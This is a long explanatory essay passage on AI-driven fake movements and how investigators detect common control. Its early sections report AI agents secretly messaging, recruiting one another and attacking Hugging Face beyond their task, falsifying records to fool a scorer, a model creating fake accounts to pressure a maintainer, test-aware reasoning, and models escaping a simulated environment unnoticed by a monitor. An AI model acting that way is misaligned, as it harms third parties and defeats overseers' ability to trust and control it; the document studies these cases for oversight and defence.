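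This version avoids the weakest step in the argument from unintended goals, because a person chooses the goal and training gives it to every copy. It also requires a human culprit to give the order, and the training leaves data, code and records behind. Outsiders can question the finished model thousands of times under different conditions, which nobody could do with Yevno Azef. A loyalty that affected behaviour only in rare circumstances might still go undetected, so Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and secure the training process against tampering.

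### What AI agents have done unasked

There appears to be no documented case of an AI system building a political movement on its own initiative. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes the nearest thing to a following. It collects cases in which chatbots took on mystical personas during long conversations. Their users then posted the personas' writings online, gathered in forums and sometimes campaigned for AI rights. A model could have produced much of this by telling receptive users what they responded to, without trying to build a movement.

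There is much better evidence that AI agents can organise one another. In July 2026 OpenAI gave a hacking test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. Flaws in the test made some of the tasks impossible. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

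The AI agents also divided the work. The one that started the message board passed its research to another with a larger budget. The investigators estimate that this second agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. Of 30 AI agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. It appointed recruiters, who pressed AI agents near the end of their budgets to risk their own tasks for the good of the group. Of 533 AI agents that were on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon took part in it, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

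This weakens the objection about separate copies. Many copies did pursue a shared aim for days, and some accepted a loss to help the rest. But that aim was to get a passing score. They thought an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of what an AI agent had done. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated reason for tampering was to fool the scorer. In a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

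The effort did not involve politics, and it faded once many of the runs ended on 12 July. The recruits were also unusually easy to win over because most were copies of one model facing the same test, whereas a human activist would have needed another reason to join.

The investigators could not settle whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, because the agreed scope of their investigation excluded that question. OpenAI has said that AI agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigators could not query the model responsible for most of the activity. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, even though it had produced about 5 per cent of the activity. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

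A second incident that month came closer to astroturfing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models' hacking skills when some of them acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

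The model had invented supporters without permission, for an audience of one. It did so while working on a hacking task, so the incident is evidence of the methods a model may choose, but little evidence of lasting goals. Still, it shows that a model can create fake people without being asked.

### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated. If it sincerely believed that, its behaviour might reveal little about what it would do to real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by placing the model in simulated copies of the original test. The model gave invalid reasons for thinking the targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave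 similar results. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) added to the uncertainty in December, reporting that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

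Such suspicion could make tests much less likely to catch a model with a hidden goal. Suppose the model would act on that goal in one out of ten tests it didn't suspect, but never when it suspected a test. If it suspected nothing, 100 tests would almost certainly catch it. If it suspected 96 of them, the other four would have only about a 34 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.9⁴). The real loss is probably smaller, because considering that something may be a test is weaker than believing it is. A model may also suspect a test and have nothing to hide.

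Developers can try to make up for this by monitoring models at work, but that is becoming harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's finding, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One is that models write down their reasoning, where a monitor can read it. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

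AISI also had models try to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected setup, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The Mythos 5.2 model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It still refused in 64 per cent of rounds, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all rounds.

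The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This supports the sceptics, because secretly running a movement would take thousands of actions over many months, and people would see many of those actions. A model that can hide 40 minutes of mathematics might be able to hide a motive, but it would still have to send messages that a monitor could detect.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the wider risk in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public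 version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR based its agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. If METR is right, the risk will grow as models become more capable, unless safeguards and alignment training also improve.

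## Technical evidence of common control

A person or AI system that secretly runs both sides of a conflict has to use accounts, websites and software. These can leave signs that one operator controls groups that seem separate or even hostile to each other. AI makes some of these signs easier to avoid, barely affects others and adds a new one.

| Sign | What AI does to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated wording | Weakens it | A model can reword every post, though the meaning may stay similar |
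| Close timing | Weakens it | AI agents can vary when they post, although simple scheduling software could already do this |
| Working hours | Weakens it | AI agents can post day and night |
| Network structure | Weakens it in part | Personas can attract real followers, but they still tend to boost one another |
| Account creation dates | Leaves it mostly intact | Operators still need many accounts at once, unless they buy old ones |
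| Shared servers and domains | Leaves it intact | Websites need hosting, whoever writes them |
| Payment records | Leaves it intact | Somebody pays for accounts, servers and staff |
| Logs held by AI providers | Creates it | Prompts and stored files can record the plan itself |

### Building a network of linked accounts

Most detection methods assume that independent people rarely do the same unusual things again and again. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method based on this idea. With retweets as the shared behaviour, it works as follows:

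1. List which accounts retweeted which tweets. Drop accounts with too few retweets to judge.
2. Give rare tweets more weight. Thousands of people may retweet a celebrity, so having that tweet in common means little. A standard weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that retweeted the tweet.
3. Compare every pair of accounts. If **a** and **b** are the two accounts' lists of weights, their similarity is **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|). This is 0 if they have no retweets in common and 1 if their lists match.
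4. Compare the result with chance. Shuffle the retweets among the accounts many times, keeping each account's activity and each tweet's popularity the same, and count how often a pair comes out as similar as it really was.
5. Keep the links that chance does not explain, and extract the clusters of accounts that they join. Then read the posts.

Pacheco and colleagues proposed the shuffling as future work. In their study of tweets about the Syrian civil war, they instead kept the most similar 0.5 per cent of links.

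The comparison with chance matters because unlikely matches between accounts occur by coincidence on large platforms. Suppose every account retweets 20 tweets picked at random from 10,000. The chance that two particular accounts have five in common is about 3 in 10 billion. But 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so one or two pairs would be expected to share five by chance.

Ordinary supporters of a cause retweet the same things, and shuffling does not fully allow for that, so researchers need a control group of ordinary users from the same debate. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* (Wang and colleagues) reported that thirteen states' covert Twitter accounts had interacted strategically with one another. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with control users who had discussed the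 same topics at the same time. It ran 197 tests and found no statistically significant sign of coordination between states. Accounts from Qatar had seemed connected to those from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, but the control users showed similar patterns.

Franziska Keller and colleagues developed a simpler test using a South Korean secret service campaign from 2012. It links accounts that post or repost the same message within a short time of each other. Schoch and colleagues applied it, with a one-minute limit, to the Internet Research Agency's American campaign, where it identified more than 80 per cent of the agency's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary users. They also applied it to a German campaign for COVID-19 vaccination that they judged to be genuine. Its supporters posted matching messages about as rarely as random users did, which suggests that the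 test can distinguish at least some real movements from fake ones.

Schoch and colleagues think the test works because hired staff copy posts to save effort, and managers cannot easily check how much effort they put in. The staff also posted mostly in office hours and less on days off. An AI model can write a new version of a post almost as easily as an operator can copy the old one, which removes much of the reason for copying. Schroeder and colleagues point out that AI agents can also stay active around the clock. If a person still gives the instructions, that person's working hours may show up in the AI provider's logs even when they no longer show up in the posts.

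No single behaviour exposed every campaign, even before operators had good language models. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* (Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson, 2023) found that Chinese and Iranian campaigns from 2019 showed little or no rapid sharing of the same links compared with a baseline.

In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) tested earlier detection methods on operations from six countries. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen controlled account a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With the methods' published settings, the average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.61. Combining five behaviours and looking for accounts that resembled many others raised the average to 0.83. A model that learned from known examples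 did better still. Across all six countries, about 95 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to an operation, and it found 70 per cent of all the accounts that belonged to one. But these examples, like Schoch and colleagues' data, came from operations that Twitter had already caught.

### Tests on AI-written campaigns

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detectors on campaigns written by AI. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They added fake channels to their copy of the data, in groups of 5 to 20, without posting anything on Telegram. An AI model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each fake channel, plus one or four that pushed an invented story. Because the researchers knew which channels were fake, they could measure the detectors' errors exactly.

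| What the detector looks for | Campaign that it catches | AUC | Change by the operator | AUC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Close timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | No link | About 0.5 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, with a vague story | 0.87–0.94 |

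The first three detectors became useless after changes that an operator could make with almost no effort. The fourth compares the meaning of posts, and it still worked when half the channels were in Russian and half in English. It performed much worse on quiet campaigns than its AUC suggests. In those campaigns, on average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious was fake.

This detector could catch 80 per cent of the fake channels in the hardest campaign only by also flagging about 17 per cent of the genuine ones. With ten fake channels among roughly 200, about eight flags would be correct and 32 wrong. The detector wrongly flagged 30 per cent of channels offering "alternative" geopolitics and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same sources look alike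 whether or not anyone coordinates them, so a platform that relied on this detector would punish some political communities more than others.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which AI models ran the ordinary channels as well. Every detector failed in this simulation. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the whole population looked like one campaign. Real platforms could become similarly uniform if more people let AI write their posts. Two independent operators might also appear connected because they used the same model.

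The fake channels had only two weeks of history, and the operator never reacted to detection. A patient real-world operator could spend months building up channels and adjusting them in response to detection, so the error rates may be higher than these.

### Detectors of bots and AI text

Another approach is to check whether a machine runs an account or wrote its posts. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency and three dubious websites. They called it "fox8", after one of the sites. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) explains that they found it because the operator had carelessly let some accounts post ChatGPT's refusals, including the phrase "as an AI language model".

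Botometer, a bot detector from Menczer's group, recognised almost none of the accounts. OpenAI's detector of AI text did better on a test set with equal numbers of bots and humans. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bots caught with the share of flags that are right, reached 0.84. But when Yang and Menczer applied the threshold behind that score to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, the detector labelled 815 as bots. They checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short posts such as "thank you" and "amen" had scored as AI text.

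Newer detectors do better on the kind of text they trained on. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had AI models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Existing detectors scored an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.70 on these imitations. The team's own best detectors scored about 0.96 on them, but only about 0.72 on posts from the fox8 study. An operator can choose a model or style that the detector has never seen, so the lower figure is a better guide to real use.

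Even a perfect detector of AI text would provide little evidence about common control, because many genuine activists use AI to write or translate, and a covert operator can pay people to write instead.

In a 2026 article republished by Stuff, Menczer argues that timing, movements through the network and the way stories develop can still reveal AI agents that share a goal. The article gives no error rates, and the Telegram results show that simple timing tests are easy to defeat. Menczer also notes that researchers have lost access to the platform data they need for this work.

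### What a flag is worth

Controlled accounts are usually rare, which makes a detector's flags less reliable than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts and one operator controls 1,000 of them. A detector catches 90 per cent of the controlled accounts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest:

- Correct flags: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- Wrong flags: 0.02 × 99,000 = 1,980
- Share of flags that are right: 900 / 2,880, or about 31 per cent

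If the operator controlled only 100 accounts, 4 per cent of the flags would be right. Luceri and colleagues' figure of 95 per cent also depends on how common such accounts are. About 6 per cent of the accounts in their data belonged to an operation, and more of the flags would be wrong on a platform where such accounts are rarer.

A second test can greatly reduce the share of false flags. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, 810 controlled accounts and about 40 genuine ones will fail both, so about 95 per cent of the accounts still flagged will be controlled. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because genuine supporters who react to the same news tend to post similar things at similar times, and may fail both tests for that reason.

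A detector's apparent accuracy also depends on which genuine accounts it is tested on. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random samples of users make detectors seem more accurate than they are, and recommends testing detectors on people who post as often as bots do. Detectors of controlled opposition should be tested on committed activists, who post a lot, know one another and repeat slogans on purpose. On one day in 2018, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found contained 404 accounts tweeting through an app used to campaign for stricter gun laws. The app posted on its users' behalf, so the accounts were coordinated, but this does not show that the users were fake.

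### When the two sides disagree

Methods that group accounts by agreement can fail to link opposing groups run by one operator. The personas on each side share different links, retweet different people and say opposite things, so they are sorted into separate clusters. Pacheco and colleagues found separate clusters for and against the Hong Kong protests, and again for and against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. Different operators may well have run them, but a single operator working on both sides would have produced much the same clusters.

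Signs that do not depend on opinion work better. In another case, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that had used the same Twitter handle at different times. They found six accounts that had shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. Some kept changing sides, and they appeared to be raising money from supporters of both sides. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for two hostile movements to share handles.

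Copied posts also linked the Internet Research Agency's left-wing and right-wing accounts. When Schoch and colleagues connected accounts that had posted or reposted the same messages, the two sides formed a single connected network. For instance, accounts posing as black activists and accounts posing as black gun supporters had both used the hashtag #OscarsSoWhite. A careful operator could probably remove this link by using AI to keep the two sides' posts distinct.

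Investigators can also compare when groups of accounts start, pause and stop. Schoch and colleagues found accounts that did this together in every campaign they studied. Real opponents also become active at the same time, because they respond to the same events and to each other, so a shared peak on the day of a protest is weak evidence of common control. A simultaneous pause on an ordinary day would be stronger evidence.

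### Servers, payments and AI logs

Evidence from outside the posts is often better for connecting opponents. The three fox8 websites had the same IP address and apparently the same design, and their owner had registered them within two days of each other. The combination is much stronger evidence than the shared address alone, since large hosting companies put many unrelated sites at one address. Shared hosting and near-simultaneous articles also helped tie LKM's sites to one operator.

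Account creation dates are less dependable. Most of LKM's commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025, but most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old. An operator can avoid a suspicious burst of new accounts by buying old ones, though investigators may be able to trace the payment.

Payment records can link two sides when nothing else does, but they can also mislead. An agency may have customers on both sides, as LKM may have had, and rival campaigns may buy accounts from the same seller. An investigator therefore needs to know who ordered and paid for the work on each side. AI does not change that problem, although an operator who uses it to replace staff makes fewer payments.

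Logs held by AI providers are the most useful new source of evidence. Anthropic could connect the accounts in the MEK-linked operation because they used the same AI agent platform and instructions, even though they shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic could also tell from its logs that one customer was behind the S2T posts both for and against Iran's government, which nobody could have proved from the posts alone.

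Operators also tell AI models things they would never publish. People working for Iranian state bodies hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but named their institutions and roles in their prompts.

But logs record which account made a request, and that account may not belong to the person responsible. In a separate criminal case, hackers stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks. An investigator who looked only at the account's owner would have blamed the company. A shared template can also mislead. The Kenyan operator who produced political tweets in batches of 50 used the same template to advertise shops, so finding it in two campaigns might show only that they shared a marketer. And if an operator runs an open-weight model on private computers, no provider has logs to search.

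### From shared accounts to a controlled movement

If investigators use technical evidence to prove that one operator runs 50 accounts in each of two opposing movements, they have shown that the operator is present in both, but not yet that the operator influences or controls either.

Even the number of accounts may be wrong, because people persuaded by a campaign start to resemble it. In one test in the simulated Telegram, 15 ordinary channels repeated the fake channels' story in their own words, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of them. An investigator could therefore mistake independent people influenced by the operator for accounts the operator controls.

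Coordination also does not prove that anyone is giving orders. Pacheco and colleagues say that their method does not reveal the intent behind coordination or whether it is authentic. The USC simulation showed that AI agents can coordinate without direct human control, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes the same.

The order of events can help show whether a persona influenced a group. If the persona proposes a march and the group adopts the plan a day later, influence becomes more likely, particularly if members had opposed marching before. But the persona may only have repeated what people were already discussing in a private chat or at a meeting, where no detector could pick it up.

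In the Houston case, Facebook's records tied both protest pages to one agency, but they could not show how the counter-protesters had organised.

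## How courts, records and witnesses test a claim of control

Account data can tie a fake protester to an office in St Petersburg, but it seldom shows who decided that a movement should march, who paid, or which members knew about an outside sponsor. Courts can question people about this under oath. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with these questions twice in cases against the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that the state wanted to ban while paying some of its leaders for information.

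### The first case against the NPD

Only the Constitutional Court can ban a German party, and only if the party seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. After a series of racist attacks in 2000, the federal government and both chambers of parliament applied to ban the NPD in early 2001. Much of their evidence consisted of statements by NPD officials.

In January 2002, after the judges had scheduled hearings, the Interior Ministry phoned to tell them that one of those officials was an informant for a state intelligence service, according to Rensmann's *Procedural Fairness in a Militant Democracy*. More names soon followed. The German weekly Jungle World reported that one exposed informant said the service had suggested he stand for deputy chairman of his state branch. The application for the ban quoted another informant, the deputy head of the party's youth wing, who had spoken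 of a right to "self-defence" against the German state.

The government side refused to name all its informants in the National Democratic Party, but said they made up less than 15 per cent of the party's leadership on each of three dates. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Discontinuation of proceedings regarding the prohibition of the National Democratic Party* (2003) adds that each state leadership contained one or two informants on average.

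The case ended in March 2003. Four judges wanted to continue and three wanted to stop, but any decision against a party needed six votes. Rensmann finds this reasoning weak, because three judges could block a ruling against the NPD but should not have been able to end the case alone.

The judges also disagreed about what the informants' presence meant. The three thought that having people with divided loyalties in the leadership made the trial unfair, even if those people had passed on nothing about the party's defence. The four saw "not even the slightest indication" that state control had replaced the party's own decision-making. They added that if the state had determined the party's programme, the NPD would no longer count as a party, so the application to ban it would fail.

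The three judges' standard suits a trial, because a party can't prepare its defence freely while its opponent has people on the party's executive. It would be too low to support a historian's claim that the state ran the NPD.

### What the state had to prove the second time

The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, decided in December 2012 to try again to have the NPD banned. Jungle World, citing *Der Spiegel*, counted eleven informants in the party's leadership a year earlier. The authorities said they had cut those ties by April 2012, according to the Bundestag's *V-Leute Problematik im NPD-Verbotsverfahren*. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's ruling, *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 17. Januar 2017*, also records the Bundesrat's figures showing that, across the whole party, police and intelligence sources never made up more than 2.5 per cent of members or 6.6 per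 cent of executive committee members between 2008 and 2013.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) set out what the state had to show:

- It had withdrawn all informants and undercover officers from the party's federal and state executive committees, at the latest when it announced that it would seek a ban.
- It had not kept in touch with former informants to get information, a practice known as "after-care".
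- Its evidence did not come from informants. If doubts remained after a full investigation, the court could not use the material.
- It had not spied on the party's legal strategy, and would not use anything it learned about that strategy by accident.

A serious breach would normally end the case, unless the danger from the party clearly outweighed it.

The judges accepted that it is usually impossible to trace how much an informant has influenced a party. They therefore required the state to prove that it had withdrawn its informants, rather than requiring the NPD to prove that the informants had influenced it.

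Most of that proof was signed statements by the federal and state interior ministers. The judges treated these as witness evidence and reasoned that a minister who lied would be taking a large personal and political risk. In 2015 the judges asked for more evidence, and the Bundesrat supplied internal instructions and partly blacked-out records of the withdrawals. The NPD replied that these documents covered only the eleven informants the state had admitted to and could not rule out others. That was true, but the party had none of the specific facts the court required to cast serious doubt on the statements.

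The party's programme was harder to assess, because nine of the 187 delegates at the convention that adopted it were state sources. The Bundesrat answered that the votes had not been close. Nine delegates switching sides could have reversed a vote only if the margin was under 18, though they might also have persuaded other delegates. The court accepted the programme as the party's own. It found no informants on the drafting commission or the executive committees, and the party's leaders had endorsed the text afterwards.

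In the end, the court unanimously refused the ban for a different reason. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) explains that the NPD wanted to abolish the democratic order but that nothing suggested it could succeed.

The court's method would be harder to apply to AI personas. An agency normally knows who its informants are, so a minister can find out before signing. But the minister might not know that a contractor's personas had joined a party's online committees. A court would have to ask specifically about contractors and software, and require someone who knew the answer to sign.

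### Following the money

Payment records can show whether two campaigns had the same operator. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments when it asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York attorney general's report *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced more than 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, while a 19-year-old student had used software to submit 7.7 million against it.

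The investigators had the power to demand documents, so they could rule out a single operator behind the fakes in these two opposing campaigns. The broadband campaign had hired marketing firms to collect comments from real people, but the firms had invented them. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies paying for the campaign knew about the fraud, though they thought the campaign had ignored warning signs.

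Investigators can sometimes find out who paid from public registers, without a court order, but American registers have large gaps. Political committees report their donors, while many nonprofits that campaign on issues don't have to name theirs publicly. Federal lobbying reports cover contacts with officials and leave out most appeals to the public. Since March 2025, companies formed in the United States have not had to report their real owners to the Treasury. Federal law bans foreign money in elections for office, but the Federal Election Commission decided in 2021 that the ban did not cover a state ballot measure. Some states have since passed their own bans.

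The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people to register if they do political work in the United States for a foreign government, party or company. It covers work done at a foreign sponsor's "request" as well as work done under its control, so registration does not prove control. In February 2025 the Justice Department said it would bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

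Governments can also use registration to discredit genuine groups. Russia's 2012 law forced many organisations that received foreign money to call themselves "foreign agents". The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that Russia had violated the rights of 73 of them.

### Rules on advertising, platforms and AI labels

The European Union requires more disclosure from political advertisers. Since October 2025, a political advertisement there has had to carry a label and a notice that identifies the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls it, and states the amount spent. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such advertising in the three months before an election or referendum. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, so their archives will contain less of this information. The rules also do little to uncover an operator who uses unpaid posts by personas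 and ignores the duty to disclose.

The EU's Digital Services Act helps more with personas because it requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The EU's AI Act takes a third approach. From August 2026, it was due to require AI systems to tell people when they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. The Commission had proposed giving existing systems more time to add the mark. These rules mainly affect people who intend to comply, because an operator running a modified open-weight model can leave out both the notice and the mark. A genuine activist who labels an AI-written leaflet may also look more suspicious than a fake activist who leaves theirs unlabelled.

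American rules are more scattered. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule specifically on AI in campaign advertising, saying its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied to any technology. By 2025 more than half the states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Most of these laws deal with false images or recordings of candidates and would not cover an invented activist who posts only text.

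### Evidence that remains when AI replaces staff

An operator who replaces writers with AI still leaves payment records. Banks must check who their customers are, and courts can order cloud companies to hand over records and AI companies to hand over conversations. In November 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers. A court investigating a covert operation would need fewer conversations, but also the users' identities.

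A court's power to obtain records has limits. A provider may have deleted the data before anyone can persuade a judge to order its disclosure. If the operator runs the model on private computers abroad, the court may need help from a government that is unwilling to give it.

Fewer human witnesses remain, and the law may not protect them. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers. Someone who discovered that their employer was secretly running a protest group would usually need protection from a different law. The most useful witness might work for a supplier, such as an accountant who notices that two opposing campaigns belong to the same customer.

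Meeting in person is still a good test of whether someone exists, since an online persona can't attend. A video call is weaker evidence. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a call on which the other participants were deepfakes.

But a real person can attend a meeting under false pretences. In New Orleans, actors went to public meetings in 2017 and 2018 to support a power plant proposed by the utility company Entergy. They typically received $60 for attending and $200 for speaking. Some told The Lens, a local news site, about the payments, and the city council opened an investigation. Entergy blamed its contractors, but the investigators concluded that it knew or should have known about the paid actors, and the council fined it $5 million. Hiring the actors created witnesses to the scheme, and an operator who stays online can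 avoid doing that.

### The dispute over American data centres

In 2026 opposition to data centres spread across the United States, and some supporters of the industry said China was behind it. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum telling an audience that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money".

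The investor Kevin O'Leary, who was backing a huge data centre in Utah, said the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the consultancy Elevate Strategies were Chinese "cells". The nonprofit's communications director said O'Leary had claimed there was evidence of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Brumfiel checked the nonprofit's tax records and found revenue of about 200,000 dollars in 2024, roughly what it had received each year for a decade. Elevate Strategies said nobody paid it for its posts about the project. O'Leary did not respond to Brumfiel's questions.

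Tax records can't rule out every hidden payment, but they are hard to reconcile with a sudden inflow of millions. Anyone could have checked them before making the accusation.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that came to light on 10 June, run through a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and posted them on X next to links to genuine news stories. Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no response, and it rated the activity Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale.

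OpenAI has a large stake in the dispute because it depends on data centres, which its report calls a foundation of American technological leadership. The report also links a second Chinese operation, "Tech and Tariffs", to accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI so had reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat, which makes its finding of little effect more credible. Its investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already", as quoted in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

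The finding still helped people making a stronger claim. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the finding to fuel allegations of foreign meddling. Six weeks later, six members of Congress cited it when they asked the Justice Department to investigate groups involved in AI policy. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), did not mention that OpenAI had found almost no response to the posts.

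The letter also relied on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, about nonprofits with foreign-linked funding. It named a network associated with Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China. Foreign funding is worth investigating because a payment, unlike similar opinions, could establish a connection. Investigators would then have to find out whether the money came with instructions and whether local opponents of data centres followed them.

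Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* reports that an earlier letter from House Republicans claimed the evidence "strongly suggests" foreign influence campaigns. One report the letter cited came from Power The Future, an energy advocacy group, which in its summary mainly accuses national environmental organisations and wealthy donors. These opponents are domestic, and their support for local campaigns would not show that China directed anything. TechNet, which represents technology companies, welcomed the request for an investigation.

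The opposition also crossed party lines. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) reports that Republicans headed 55 per cent of it. *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who led the House letter, was facing resistance from local officials in his strongly Republican Kentucky district.

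Gallup found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area, while a Harvard/MIT poll found 32 per cent against and 40 per cent in favour. Even the lower figure would be about 80 million adults, and posts that hardly anyone noticed can't explain opposition on that scale.

None of this rules out other Chinese operations. OpenAI notes that China's covert campaigns emphasise open-weight models, whose use OpenAI cannot see. But the possibility of an undiscovered operation is not evidence against a particular group in Utah.

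The industry also openly funds groups in the wider argument over AI. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Both cases show companies paying for political influence, but because the funders are public, neither is evidence of controlled opposition.

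### Calling real evidence fake

People who know that fakes exist may also doubt what is real. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph from a Detroit airport. Thousands of people had been there, and news organisations had filmed them. A small online movement would have much more trouble proving that its members existed.

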